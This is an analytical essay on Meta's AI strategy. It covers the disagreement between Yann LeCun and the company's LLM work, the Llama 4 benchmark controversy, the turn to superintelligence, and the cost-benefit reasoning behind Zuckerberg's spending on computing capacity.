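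In April, LeCun said that "there is no such thing as AGI", according to The Next Web's *Meta's AI chief* (2024). Pesenti had earlier taken the same position, but Zuckerberg had since promised to build AGI. In the same month, Zuckerberg vowed to spend more and to make Meta "the leading AI company in the world", and the company lost nearly $200 billion in market value. The Financial Times' *Meta AI chief says large language models will not reach human intelligence*, based on a May interview, contains LeCun's clearest account of how his work fitted with Llama. He said FAIR had turned to the longer-term goal of human-level AI because the GenAI organization was now working on "the stuff that we have a clear path towards". He considered reaching AGI "very much a scientific problem" rather than one of technology or product design, and he couldn't say which of FAIR's ideas would succeed.

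At the Hudson Forum in October 2024, Yann LeCun said it would take "years before we can get everything here to work, if not a decade", and added, "Mark Zuckerberg keeps asking me how long it's going to take." *Meta's AI chief says world models are key to 'human-level AI'* (2024), an article on the talk, also reports that he said human-level AI could be "years to decades" away.

The remark about Zuckerberg is a joke, but it shows that he was interested in dates, though he published none, and was still asking LeCun about them nine months after announcing the new goal. People close to the company had told the Financial Times that LeCun remained one of Zuckerberg's core advisers. The remark does not show whether Zuckerberg believed LeCun's answers, and believing them might not have changed much. If he had accepted all of LeCun's case, he would have expected world models to be ready in perhaps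 2034, and Meta would still have needed something to run its assistant in 2025. An LLM was the only technology available for that, so building Llama is weak evidence that Zuckerberg thought LeCun was wrong about human-level AI.

LeCun became blunter in 2025. Language Log recounts that in February he advised researchers in his Paris audience not to work on LLMs, while Meta was training one of the world's best-known LLMs and trying to hire people to improve it. In a May interview, he said that reaching human-level AI by scaling up LLMs was "just not going to happen."

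### Who built what, and who reported to whom

Meta's LLM work began at FAIR. *Meta's AI research lab is 'dying a slow death,' some insiders say* (Goldman, 2025) credits FAIR with the original Llama, released in February 2023, and Llama 2, released that July. A team under Manohar Paluri in the GenAI organization then took over, and GenAI led the work on Llama 3 and Llama 4. Kahn's 2024 article credits GenAI with Llama 2 as well, an understandable confusion because Meta had created GenAI early in 2023 and many of its people came from FAIR. According to The Decoder, LeCun has said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's LLM project after the first Llama. In October 2024, he said FAIR no longer used LLMs at all.

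Until January 2024 the two groups were also in different parts of the company. Meta had moved FAIR into Reality Labs, its virtual and augmented reality division, in 2022, and many researchers left as a result. Zuckerberg's announcement brought FAIR closer to GenAI. FAIR kept its name, head and research programme, though Kahn called the change a merger and Goldman called it a consolidation into a single group. Maginative's *Joelle Pineau, Head of Meta's AI Research, Announces Departure* describes a smaller change, in which FAIR moved under Chris Cox, the chief product officer, who was also responsible for GenAI. Both sides of the disagreement were therefore under the same product executive.

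LeCun did not run FAIR day to day. He had given up the director's post in 2018, and Joelle Pineau, a computer scientist at McGill University, had led the laboratory since 2023, according to Fortune's *Meta AI research division boss, face of company's 'open-source' approach* (2025). Because he had no model to release on a deadline, his public statements were less awkward than they would have been from the head of GenAI, who would have been telling customers that his own product was a dead end.

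How Meta divided its chips is harder to establish. Former employees told Goldman that FAIR got less computing power than the generative AI teams, and Meta would not comment. Many of the researchers behind the first Llama left in 2023 after a struggle over computing resources with another Meta team, whose rival model the company eventually abandoned. Both teams were building language models, so this was not an early dispute over LeCun's criticism of LLMs.

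Inside Meta, each side also had doubts about the other. Some insiders blamed FAIR's academic culture for the company's late start in generative AI. One former employee told the Financial Times that the work on world models was "vague fluff" and felt like "a lot of flag planting".

### Pineau leaves, and Llama gets the AGI label

On 1 April 2025 Pineau announced that she would leave at the end of May, after eight years. "It is time to create space for others to pursue the work," she wrote. She did not mention any disagreement, and she told Goldman she was still enthusiastic about Meta's strategy. In her farewell post, which TipRanks quotes, she described FAIR's goal as "Advanced Machine Intelligence", LeCun's preferred term, rather than AGI.

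Meta had no successor ready, so LeCun took charge of FAIR temporarily while the company looked for someone from outside. The phrase about a slow death came from one of the seven former employees Goldman spoke to, though others felt the same way. More than half of the first Llama paper's 14 authors had left within six months of its publication, and at least eight top researchers had gone in the past year. LeCun told Goldman that this was "most definitely not the death of FAIR". He thought GenAI was good for the laboratory because it left FAIR free to work on long-term research. Several of the former employees concluded from the same transfer of work that FAIR was losing out.

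Some of them did not mind. William Falcon, who did part of his doctoral research at FAIR, thought the lab had enjoyed a honeymoon period and that a return to products was natural. Erik Meijer, whose team Meta had laid off in 2022, said it would be "great if FAIR disappears", because he thought companies should pay universities to do fundamental research.

In a memo on 27 May, Cox split the product side of Meta's AI work into two teams, according to Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025). Connor Hayes would lead an AI products team responsible for the Meta AI assistant and the AI features in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who had run GenAI, and Amir Frenkel would lead a unit named AGI Foundations, responsible for Llama and for improving reasoning, multimedia and voice. FAIR stayed separate, apart from one multimedia team that moved to the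 new unit. Nobody lost a job. Cox said he wanted each group to have more ownership of its work and to depend less on the others.

Meta now had "AGI" in the name of the unit responsible for the models that LeCun thought could not reach AGI. FAIR, the laboratory he had founded to create human-like intelligence, was elsewhere on the organization chart. The new unit mostly did what GenAI had done before, and Meta dissolved it that August, according to Capital Brief. LeCun had explained the arrangement as GenAI doing the work that had a clear path and FAIR doing the long-term science. The new name conflicted with that explanation because it made the Llama team responsible, on paper, for the long-term goal as well.

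### Why Meta kept both

A company could have at least four reasons to pay for Llama while employing a chief scientist who said Llama's technology was a dead end. The reasons are compatible, but they lead to different expectations about spending and staffing.

| Reason | What one would expect of budgets | What one would expect of staffing |
|---|---|---|
| A deliberate research portfolio | A protected share for FAIR, big enough to test world models properly | Strong teams on both methods, with quick replacement of leaders |
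| The recruiting value of an independent scientist | Enough for FAIR to look serious | LeCun stays prominent but has little authority, and good researchers join or stay because of him |
| Loose definitions | No separate budget for AGI, so nobody has to choose | Teams with different aims use the same words |
| Division of labour between research and products | Most of the computing power goes to products | People and projects move to product teams as the work matures |

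The portfolio explanation is the most flattering, and it makes financial sense. FAIR had about 1,000 employees in 2025, according to the Financial Times, as cited by Goldman. If each cost Meta $1 million a year (an invented figure), the total would be $1 billion, or about 1.5% of the up to $65 billion that Meta planned to spend on AI infrastructure that year. That would be a good price for insurance against LeCun being right. If success with world models were worth $100 billion to Meta, FAIR would cover its staff costs by raising the chance of success by one percentage point each year.

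LeCun's account partly supports this explanation. In 2026, after he had left Meta, he said that both Zuckerberg and the company's technology chief had backed his research, according to The Next Web. A former FAIR researcher told Goldman that companies keep their long-term laboratories because periods of exploiting known ideas alternate with periods of looking for new ones. The complaint about chips is also weaker than it seems, because FAIR could have had much less computing power than GenAI and still had plenty, given that one per cent of what Meta had promised would have equalled 6,000 H100s.

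The Financial Times put FAIR's headcount at about 500 in May 2024. If both its figures are right and cover the same people, the laboratory doubled in size during the year in which former employees thought it was dying. One figure may have left out part of the laboratory. Either way, the figures don't show that Meta was understaffing FAIR.

FAIR may well have worked as a hedge, but there is no sign that anyone planned it as one. Someone who holds two investments as a hedge usually decides how much to put into each and when to move money between them. No such rule has come to light at Meta. The company moved FAIR between divisions twice in about two years, for reasons that had more to do with the metaverse and then with chatbots than with testing LeCun's theory. It also had to look for a new head of FAIR after Pineau resigned.

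There is good evidence that recruiting mattered, though most of it concerns Zuckerberg's announcement and not LeCun's dissent. Zuckerberg told The Verge that he wanted to convey the new goal because "a lot of the best researchers want to work on the more ambitious problems". Kahn thought the chip totals served the same purpose, since researchers want to work where the computers are. He also recalled that Pesenti had dismissed AGI as "technobabble", and read the announcement as a message to researchers that Meta had changed its mind. The announcement is therefore weaker evidence about timelines, because a company may advertise an ambitious goal to hire people without having decided that the goal is any closer.

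LeCun could have helped Meta hire, because he was famous and his freedom to contradict the chief executive advertised the freedom FAIR offered researchers. One former researcher remembered FAIR as a place where "you could pitch a project to your manager and just do it". LeCun valued this freedom enough to choose a role at his start-up that would preserve it, according to *Computer scientist Yann LeCun*. But his presence did not keep the people Meta most needed for Llama. Maginative's *Meta Splits AI Division to Speed Up Product Rollouts Amid Talent Exodus* lists where some of them went, including Anthropic, Cohere and Microsoft AI, and two others had founded Mistral, a French LLM company. These were mostly places to build more language models. LeCun may have been an excellent recruiter for FAIR, but he was a poor one for an LLM team because he told researchers not to work on LLMs.

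Zuckerberg would not say what general intelligence was, so nobody could show that Llama was failing to approach it. Press accounts of FAIR's goal also differed. The Financial Times wrote in 2024 that LeCun was working towards "superintelligence", but Fortune (2025) reported that FAIR had never claimed to be pursuing it. When Pineau resigned, Meta told Goldman that FAIR's goal was advanced machine intelligence, LeCun's term, and also promised products that would come closer to "human-level experiences". Less than seven weeks later, Cox used "AGI" for the Llama unit.

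Vague wording could hide a disagreement about the target or the date, but not one about the method. LeCun said repeatedly in newspapers, lectures and podcasts that LLMs would fall short, and everyone at Meta who cared must have known it. They tolerated the open disagreement, so something other than vague wording must explain why it did so little harm.

Division of labour explains the most. It explains why Llama moved from FAIR to GenAI, as one would expect once a research project becomes a product, and why researchers moved in the same direction. It also explains why LeCun had no product duties and why FAIR had a smaller share of the chips, if the former employees are right about that. LeCun described the arrangement this way at the time, and it resembles Schroepfer's account from 2020, when the company was willing to wait for results and judged its laboratory by what eventually reached users.

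The arrangement was supposed to carry ideas from FAIR into products, but that description fits less well after Llama. According to The Decoder, LeCun later complained that the product teams had ignored "really cool stuff" from research in favour of what was safe and proven. He was hardly neutral by then, and product teams with deadlines have good reasons to prefer methods that already work. Still, his complaint suggests that by 2025 the two groups shared little besides a boss.

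The arrangement also depended on GenAI's products keeping Meta competitive, so that Zuckerberg could wait ten years for LeCun's research. In April 2025, a few days after Pineau's announcement, GenAI released Llama 4, which was a disappointment.

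## Llama 4 and the turn to superintelligence, April to August 2025

On 5 April 2025, Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, that anyone could download. Its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), also previewed Behemoth, a far larger model still in training. All three used a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only part of the network. Maverick has 400 billion parameters, the numbers a network learns, but uses only 17 billion for any one token, which reduces the computation needed to run it. Meta called Maverick the best model in its class at handling text and images together, and said it beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on a broad range of tests.

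Meta also said that Scout could take in 10 million tokens at once, up from 128,000 for Llama 3. But Meta used inputs of at most 256,000 tokens in the main stages of training, so it was relying on Scout to handle inputs about 40 times as long. The Decoder (2025) reported that the new models showed promise on standard tests but struggled with long inputs. Fortune (2026) later described Llama 4 as "widely panned as a dud". *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a set of technical notes with nearly the same title as Meta's announcement, reported that Behemoth was still only a preview in January 2026.

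### The version that Meta tested

Much of the argument about Llama 4 was over the score of 1417 that Meta advertised for Maverick on LMArena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the answer they prefer. The site turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. A model rated *d* points above another should win a fraction 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their contests, so a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of the time.

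Meta earned the 1417 score with "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", a version it had tuned for conversation and that people could not download. The announcement did mention an "experimental chat version", but in a sentence about how much performance Maverick offered for its price. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena did not specifically forbid customized models and that Meta had labelled its entry correctly. But visitors were not told that the result did not apply to the free model. Meta told The Verge, somewhat evasively, that it experimented with all kinds of versions.

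LMArena said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customized the model to appeal to human voters. The site changed its rules and published more than 2,000 of the contests, in which the experimental Maverick tended to give longer answers than its opponents, with more formatting and many emoticons. LMArena then tested the downloadable Maverick, which did worse than several older models, including GPT-4o.

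*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit of the site's data, found that Meta privately tested 27 models there in March 2025 alone, just before the release. Google, the next most active company, tested 10. Including the site's separate vision leaderboard, Meta tested 43.

Testing many versions raises the best score even if none is better than the others. Suppose all 27 versions were equally good and luck typically moved each rating up or down by, say, 10 points. The highest rating would then be about 20 points too high on average. Collecting more votes on the winner would remove this luck, but the company would still have the other advantage of running so many tests, which is learning what kind of answer voters like. Neither advantage would have misled anyone about the free model if Meta had released the version it tested.

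A more serious accusation was that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test sets, the questions used to grade models, which could inflate its scores. The rumour came from an online post about a Meta employee who had supposedly resigned over it. The post also tied Joelle Pineau's resignation to the affair, according to Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark*. Pineau ran FAIR, which did not build Llama 4, and she had mentioned no disagreement when she resigned. Ahmad Al-Dahle, then head of GenAI, replied that the claim about test sets was "simply not true" and that "we would never do that". He blamed the uneven quality users noticed on software that still needed stabilizing.

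LeCun told the Financial Times, in *Computer scientist Yann LeCun*, that the "results were fudged a little bit", and said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. This is compatible with Al-Dahle's denial that Meta trained on test sets. A company could do what LeCun described without training on test questions, and the evidence that Meta trained on them remains a rumour. LeCun was leaving Meta when he spoke to the paper, and he had not worked on Llama 4. The LMArena episode supports his account for one benchmark, and Fortune wrote in 2026 that Meta had later admitted to using specialized, unreleased versions.

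### Behind other language models

In July 2026, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, explained the failure more fully to Big Technology. He said that by the time of Llama 4, Meta had none of "the pathfinding the other labs still had going", and so was behind on reasoning, mixture of experts and several other important techniques. The launch announcement supports his account. Llama 4 was Meta's first mixture-of-experts release, and Meta described even Behemoth as state of the art only among "non-reasoning models". OpenAI had released its first reasoning model seven months earlier.

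Bosworth's account is close to LeCun's complaint that the product teams had stuck to what was safe and proven. Bosworth was staying at Meta and LeCun had left on poor terms with its new AI leadership, so their agreement is some evidence that GenAI explored too little. They are unlikely to have agreed on what it should have explored, because Bosworth's list consists of ways to improve LLMs, while LeCun wanted Meta to pursue something other than LLMs.

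Llama 4's failure did not support LeCun's claim that LLMs were the wrong method, because the models that outperformed it were also LLMs. The natural lesson for Zuckerberg was that Meta was bad at building them, which he could fix by hiring people who were good at it. He would have had more reason to wonder whether LeCun was right if every company's new model had disappointed in April 2025.

According to LeCun, Zuckerberg was very upset, "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved", and sidelined the whole GenAI organization. Bosworth said Meta had treated AI as one of its many bets until Llama 4, after which Zuckerberg came to see it as "foundational to the entire company". If Bosworth is right, Zuckerberg's January 2024 promise to build general intelligence looks less significant than it sounded, because Meta continued to treat AI as one bet among several for more than a year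 afterward.

### The call and the memo

Zuckerberg began asking people outside the company for advice in April 2025, soon after the release of Llama 4. He and Alexandr Wang described this in October 2026 on a podcast hosted by Stripe co-founder John Collison. The episode summary (Cheeky Pint, 2026, *Muse Wonder*) calls what followed a "complete talent reboot".

Wang was in a staff meeting at Scale AI when Zuckerberg messaged him on WhatsApp to ask whether he had time for a call. Zuckerberg recalled that the call lasted about 44 minutes. According to Witman, Wang sent Zuckerberg a long memo two days later, which Zuckerberg summed up as "here's what I think I would do if I were in your position".

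Zuckerberg recalled two principles from Wang's memo. The first was talent density, meaning that a laboratory needs a few extremely good researchers rather than many people. The second was to be ready to throw out existing work and start again. This suited Zuckerberg, who was "not happy with the trajectory" of Llama 4 and wanted a new team. For that, he needed someone who could persuade the best researchers to leave their laboratories. He had admired Wang as an entrepreneur for years, and the memo had in effect described the job Wang then got.

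The two principles, keeping the team small and excellent and starting afresh, would suit a company that only wants a better chatbot as well as one that expects superintelligence in 2028. The story is therefore much better evidence that Zuckerberg was dissatisfied with Llama than that he had changed his mind about timelines. Both men also told it in hindsight, in the week that Meta launched a new model called Muse Wonder, and had a strong incentive to make the turning point sound clear-cut. The part about Llama 4 is more credible because it reflected poorly on Zuckerberg and matches what LeCun and Bosworth said separately.

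Going by the date of the call, Zuckerberg had already spent weeks considering a fresh start with someone else in charge when Chris Cox's reorganization of 27 May put Llama under a new unit called AGI Foundations. Either Cox did not know how far these talks had gone, or he was reorganizing the old teams while Zuckerberg looked for new ones.

### Scale AI and the price of researchers

In June, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, valuing the company at about $29 billion. Meta had already listed Scale among the partners it thanked in the Llama 4 announcement. The deal gave Meta a large stake in a supplier as well as a new chief AI officer, Wang, so the $14.3 billion cannot all be the price of hiring him. Goldman pointed out at the time that Wang was not a computer scientist and that Meta's researchers might not welcome his appointment.

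Meanwhile, Zuckerberg was recruiting from Meta's competitors. By the end of June, at least 11 researchers had joined from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said it felt as if someone were "breaking into our home", and OpenAI began to revise its pay.

The best-known figure for Meta's offers, $100 million, is uncertain. Goldman called it rumoured and applied it to total compensation. The Financial Times described offers of $100 million in sign-on bonuses, which would be considerably more generous because a signing bonus comes on top of salary and shares.

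Even if all 11 researchers had received $100 million each, they would have cost Meta $1.1 billion in a year when it planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI infrastructure. A researcher paid $100 million would cover the cost by making that infrastructure about 0.15% more valuable to Meta. A company that had already decided to buy the computers could therefore justify such offers regardless of when it expected superintelligence to arrive. The offers show how much Zuckerberg wanted to catch up, and perhaps how worried he was that other companies would keep the best people.

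The word "superintelligence" may have helped with hiring too. When news of the new lab broke, Fortune observed that pursuing superintelligence, which would once have sounded like science fiction, had become a common way for leading AI companies to attract talent. Zuckerberg had made a similar point about ambitious goals in 2024, when Meta's goal was general intelligence. He had now raised that goal to superintelligence, only weeks after Meta's latest model had failed to match its competitors.

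### "Coming into sight"

Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs in a memo to staff on 30 June. The memo opened with its main statement about timing: "As the pace of AI progress accelerates, developing superintelligence is coming into sight." He said he was "fully committed to doing what it takes for Meta to lead the way", and called Meta "uniquely positioned" to deliver superintelligence to the world, partly because it could afford more computing power than smaller labs.

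Zuckerberg used a metaphor of distance and gave no number, so the wait he had in mind could be short or long. The reason he gave was that progress is speeding up, but Meta's recent experience was a poor example of this. He must have been thinking mainly of other companies' progress, or of work that Meta had not released.

The memo put Wang in charge of MSL. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the software site GitHub, would lead its work on products and applied research. Friedman had been advising Meta for a year and had invested in Scale.

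In July, Zuckerberg made Shengjia Zhao chief scientist of MSL. This put an expert in reasoning models, an area where Bosworth said Meta was behind, in charge of developing Meta's next models. LeCun's daily work at FAIR may well have stayed the same, as he said, but his already slight influence on Meta's main models was now unlikely to grow. Zhao's appointment shows more clearly than anything in the memo which method Zuckerberg was backing. Meta confirmed that choice when it divided MSL into four groups in August.

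### The letter of 30 July

A month after the memo, Zuckerberg published *Personal Superintelligence*, which gave Meta's goal its public name. In the essay, he changed the memo's description of superintelligence from "coming into sight" to "now in sight". Meta had released no new flagship model in between, and the group meant to build one was a few weeks old.

Zuckerberg's reason was the "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves". He called the improvement "slow for now, but undeniable". The word "our" in the letter on Meta's website makes this a claim about Meta's own systems. In the accompanying video, as Goldman quotes it, he spoke only of AI systems in general. The letter does not name a system, describe an experiment or give a measurement, and nobody outside the company could check the improvement he called "undeniable".

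Nearly four months earlier, Meta's Llama 4 announcement had described methods that might count, in a loose sense, as AI systems helping to improve AI systems. Meta's engineers had used existing Llama models to judge which training examples were too easy, and discarded more than half of one set. During reinforcement learning, they alternated between training the new model and using it to pick out harder problems for its next round of training. They also used Behemoth as a teacher for Maverick.

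If Zuckerberg meant methods like these, the claim was true but unremarkable. People had designed and run the procedure and decided what to measure, and the resulting model had just been widely considered a disappointment. He could also have meant unpublished work, such as AI agents that find ways to make Meta's training software faster. He had discussed self-improvement in April, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that included about 15 minutes on an "intelligence explosion", meaning self-improvement that keeps speeding up.

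A good example from Meta's laboratories would have helped, but it could not have shown by itself that superintelligence was near. Suppose one improvement makes a system better at AI research, leading to a second improvement *r* times as large, then a third *r* times as large as the second, and so on. If *r* is 0.2, the improvements shrink toward zero and total 1.25 times the first (1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + …). If *r* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. An engineer who saw only the first step or two would catch glimpses of self-improvement in both cases. To support Zuckerberg's conclusion, Meta would have needed to estimate *r*, which the letter does not do. Meta could, for example, have compared how fast its researchers progressed with and without AI help, then checked whether the gap widened with each new model.

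The letter's critics mostly raised issues other than self-improvement. Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg is pouring billions of dollars into AI ‘superintelligence’*, found the vision strangely small for the money behind it. She wrote that other AI leaders talked of unlocking the secrets of the universe, while it sounded as though Zuckerberg "just wants you to make better Reels", and she asked whether Meta shouldn't at least mention curing cancer. Tom’s Guide's *Mark Zuckerberg says AI superintelligence is 'now in sight'* quotes Mike Proulx, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, who objected that companies were already replacing people with AI and that trusting them to do the right thing would not be enough. Neither pressed Zuckerberg on the glimpses of self-improvement, and Goldman wrote that he had "acknowledged" them, as if they were established fact.

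Goldman's complaint is relevant to timelines, though she did not make the connection. Zuckerberg expected people to spend less time in productivity software and more time creating and connecting, with smart glasses as their main computing device. A very good AI assistant could bring about most of that without surpassing the best humans in virtually every field, so Zuckerberg may have meant something weaker by "superintelligence" than most people did. If so, his claim that superintelligence was "now in sight" was less startling than the headlines suggested.

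He was also writing for several audiences. Lee (2025), in *Meta Pivots on AI Under the Cover of a Superb Quarter*, thought his 616 words addressed every group that mattered to him, starting with users, then his new AI team and potential recruits. Investors were also paying attention, as Meta reported its quarterly results the same day. Gerut (2025), in *Meta’s Mark Zuckerberg laid out his AI vision that outperformed Q2 expectations*, reported that the results beat expectations and sent the shares soaring. Investors had reacted badly in April 2024 when Zuckerberg promised to spend more on AI. He now had a better moment to ask them for patience and a good reason to make the goal sound close.

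Zuckerberg also wrote in the letter that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In its Llama 4 announcement in April, Meta had still described openness as good for developers, for itself and for the world. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, took the new wording as a sign that Meta might be preparing to retreat from open models. Meta might have had reason to do so because it expected dangerous capabilities soon, or because it had just spent a fortune on researchers and did not want to give their work to competitors. The letter does not show which. The change was unwelcome to LeCun in either case, as he had made open publication of the laboratory's research a condition of joining the company in 2013 and had later insisted that Meta release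 Llama openly.

The "decisive period" in Zuckerberg's letter was the rest of the decade, which left Meta about five years. LeCun estimated that July that it would take at least five years just to get onto a good path to human-level intelligence. Researchers would therefore find that path in the summer of 2030 at the earliest, about when Zuckerberg expected the important choices to be over.

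## Acting as if superintelligence were near, July to October 2025

On 15 July, two weeks before he published the letter, Zuckerberg explained his hurry to Jessica Lessin, founder of the technology news site The Information. According to the transcript in her *Inside Zuckerberg’s AI Playbook* (2025), he said the industry was debating whether superintelligence would be possible in three, five or seven years, and added, "I don't think anyone knows the answer." He said Meta should still "bet and act as if it's going to be ready" in two to three years, because "I believe there's a shot at that."

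Zuckerberg's date is a planning assumption, and he said when he named it that he didn't know the real one. "A shot" might mean 10% or 50%. But people who quote him tend to leave out the sentence about nobody knowing. Shein (2025), in *Meta’s Plan is to 'Deliver Personal Superintelligence to Everyone'*, includes only the advice to bet. Siegler, in *Meta’s AI Relativity Theory*, also omits the sentence and describes Zuckerberg as "more bullish" than the people debating three, five or seven years. Zuckerberg was partly to blame, since he went on to say that "if that is what you believe", you will invest hundreds of billions. He could have meant believing in the date or only that there was a shot at it.

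Zuckerberg was clearer in an interview on the Access podcast, released on 18 September (Zuckerberg and Heath, 2025, *Why Mark Zuckerberg is hyped on Meta's new glasses and superintelligence*). He said that "misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that "the risk is higher on the other side." *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta 'misspending a couple of hundred billion'* (Smith, 2025) quotes his example of a company that has built for superintelligence in five years when it is possible in three. That company, he said, would be "out of position" on what he considered the most important technology in history. He did not say which of the two dates he thought more likely.

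On 29 October, in Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), Zuckerberg told investors that some people expected superintelligence in a few years and others in "5, 7 years, or longer". He wanted to "aggressively front-load building capacity" so that Meta would be ready for "the most optimistic cases". In July he had treated the early date as something to act on, and he now explicitly described it as the optimistic end of the range.

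In three and a half months, Zuckerberg mentioned timelines of two, three, five and seven years without adopting any of them as his forecast. He may well have had one, but he could have said everything he said whether he thought the chance of superintelligence by 2028 was 70% or 15%.

Zuckerberg applied the early date to buying computers and hiring people, but not to his researchers' schedules. In Sources' *I saw Meta's new AI lab*, Alex Heath, who conducted the Access interview, quotes him as saying that he set researchers no deadlines because telling them to finish something in six or nine months would only make them cut corners.

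### What the odds have to be

Zuckerberg's reasoning is roughly that superintelligence might arrive soon, though nobody knows when. If it does and Meta is not ready, he expects the company to lose far more than it would waste by building too early. He thinks the waste would be limited because Meta could use spare computers for advertising and recommendations, or build less for a few years until it needs the capacity it already has.

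The earlier arithmetic for planning assumptions applies here. With *p* as the chance of early arrival, *L* as the loss from being unprepared and *C* as the net cost of building too soon, Meta should build early if

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

*C* is the money spent minus whatever Meta gets back by using the machines for something else. Take Zuckerberg's "couple of hundred billion" as $200 billion, and suppose that half of it is reusable and that being unprepared would cost Meta $1 trillion. *C* is then $100 billion, and the threshold is 100 / 1,100, or about 9%. If nothing is reusable, it is 200 / 1,200, or about 17%. The reuse share and the $1 trillion are illustrative, and Zuckerberg gave no figure for either. The result depends heavily on *L*:

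| Loss from being unprepared (*L*) | Threshold if half of $200 billion is reusable | Threshold if none is |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 9% | 17% |
| $300 billion | 25% | 40% |
| $100 billion | 50% | 67% |

In the top row, Zuckerberg can be right to build even if he thinks early superintelligence is quite unlikely. In the bottom row, he is right to build only if he thinks it is at least as likely as not, so his spending would start to suggest that he expects it.

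The formula treats building as all or nothing, whereas Meta had to decide how much to build. Suppose a first $200 billion removes most of the danger, and a second $200 billion, also half reusable, would save Meta only another $300 billion. The second $200 billion would be justified only if the chance of superintelligence arriving early were at least 25%, compared with 9% for the first. An argument for spending a lot therefore doesn't justify unlimited spending. When Lessin asked whether there was a limit to his capital expenditure, Zuckerberg said they would "see how the technology trends".

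Zuckerberg may not have worked out the total this way. At a White House dinner in September, he said Meta would invest at least $600 billion in the United States through 2028. An open microphone then caught him apologizing to President Trump: "I wasn't sure what number you wanted to go with." Smith reports that Susan Li, the chief financial officer, later explained that the figure covered all of Meta's planned American investment, including ordinary business operations.

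### Why he thought there was a shot

Heath asked Zuckerberg to explain the "glimpses" of self-improvement that he had given as evidence for *p* and also cited in his letter. Zuckerberg described a team at Facebook that had turned a version of Llama 4 into an autonomous agent and had it improve parts of the Facebook algorithm. He said some of its changes were the kind "a mid-level engineer would get promoted for", but that this was still a low percentage of the improvements Meta was making to Facebook and Instagram.

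This is a real example and more impressive than the filtering of training data, particularly as it came from a model that had disappointed nearly everyone. But the agent improved the software that ranks posts and did not improve Llama. Recursive self-improvement requires each agent to make the next one better at the job, and this agent did not do that. Zuckerberg accurately described it as "an AI that is building AI that makes the product better", as quoted in Sources.

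This is weak support for a date of 2028, but it may be enough to support a 9% chance, since nobody could confidently have ruled out early superintelligence in 2025. The argument is attractive because it needs only a small probability, but that is also its flaw. If *L* is $10 trillion and half the money is reusable, the threshold falls to 1%, and hardly anyone can say whether the chance of something unprecedented is 0.5% or 2%. Anyone who wants to build can therefore always justify it by choosing a large enough *L*.

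### What the computers are worth if nothing happens

On the October call, Zuckerberg described what Meta could do with any capacity that its AI researchers turned out not to need. It could use the capacity for ads and recommendations, which he described as running in a "compute-starved state". It could also sell computing power, or access to its models, to outsiders, who he said asked for this almost every week. In the very worst case, he said, Meta would have built a couple of years' worth of capacity in advance and would take "some loss and depreciation" while it grew into it.

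The advertising option is the most believable. Li told analysts that a new ad-ranking model, which uses more data and computing power than its predecessors, had raised conversions (purchases or other actions that advertisers pay for) on Instagram by more than 2% in tests. Meta was taking in $50.1 billion a quarter from ads, or about $200 billion a year. To recover $100 billion over five years, excluding electricity costs, the spare machines would have to increase that revenue by $20 billion a year, or 10%. That would take about five improvements like the one on Instagram, if they worked across all of Meta's apps and revenue rose by the same percentage as conversions.

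Ad revenue had grown 26% in the past year, so a further 10% is not absurd. But only gains that Meta could not have made with fewer computers count towards that 10%. Meta would put extra computing power to its best uses first, and it would have bought enough for those anyway. Half the money could therefore be reusable, but that is not a cautious assumption.

Selling to outsiders is a weaker fallback than it sounds, because if superintelligence is late and an AI bubble bursts, Meta will be trying to rent out its spare computers at the same time as everyone else. The weekly requests came during a boom and are a poor guide to prices in a slump. Zuckerberg himself told Heath it was "quite possible" that AI was a bubble. He said that companies building railways and fibre-optic cable had taken on too much debt, and that many went out of business when demand faltered for a year or two. Others could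 then buy their assets cheaply, which he saw as a great opportunity. A company that expects data centres to be sold off this way also has a reason to wait for the sale.

Meta loses the least money by building early and growing into the capacity when the delay is short. Suppose it builds for year three and superintelligence arrives in year five, the reverse of the podcast example. Meta has then bought capacity it needs anyway, two years early. Land, buildings and power connections keep most of their value over that time, but chips don't, because newer ones do more work for the same electricity. If chips made up two-thirds of the $200 billion and lost half their value in two years (both figures are invented), Meta would lose about $67 billion, and with *L* at $1 trillion the threshold would be about 6%. If superintelligence takes fifteen years instead, Meta will have replaced those chips several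 times and gained nothing by buying them early.

This suggests building the slow parts early and buying the chips late. Li described something similar on the call, saying Meta was "staging data center sites" so it could add capacity quickly when needed. A staged site gives Meta much of the protection at a fraction of the cost, but the formula omits this option because it only allows for building or not building.

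Meta also hurried to house its chips. Zuckerberg told Lessin that he did not want to spend four years constructing concrete buildings, so Meta was putting chips in weatherproof tents, which he said were hurricane-proof. This makes sense for someone who expects superintelligence in two or three years, because a building that takes four years would open after it had arrived. A company trying to catch up with OpenAI would also hurry, whatever its timeline.

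### What Meta loses by being late

*L* is the hardest of the three quantities to estimate and matters most. In Zuckerberg's example the company is two years late, so *L* is the loss from a two-year delay, not the whole value of superintelligence. A loss of $1 trillion would be about five years of Meta's total revenue at its late-2025 rate.

A two-year delay could be ruinous if the first company to build superintelligence stays ahead. It might do so through self-improvement, if its AI systems speed up its research so much that nobody else can catch up. It might also do so through recruitment, because a laboratory short of chips would lose its researchers and fall further behind. Zuckerberg told Lessin that researchers used to ask him how many people they would manage and now wanted "the fewest number of people reporting to me and the most GPUs" (the chips that train AI models).

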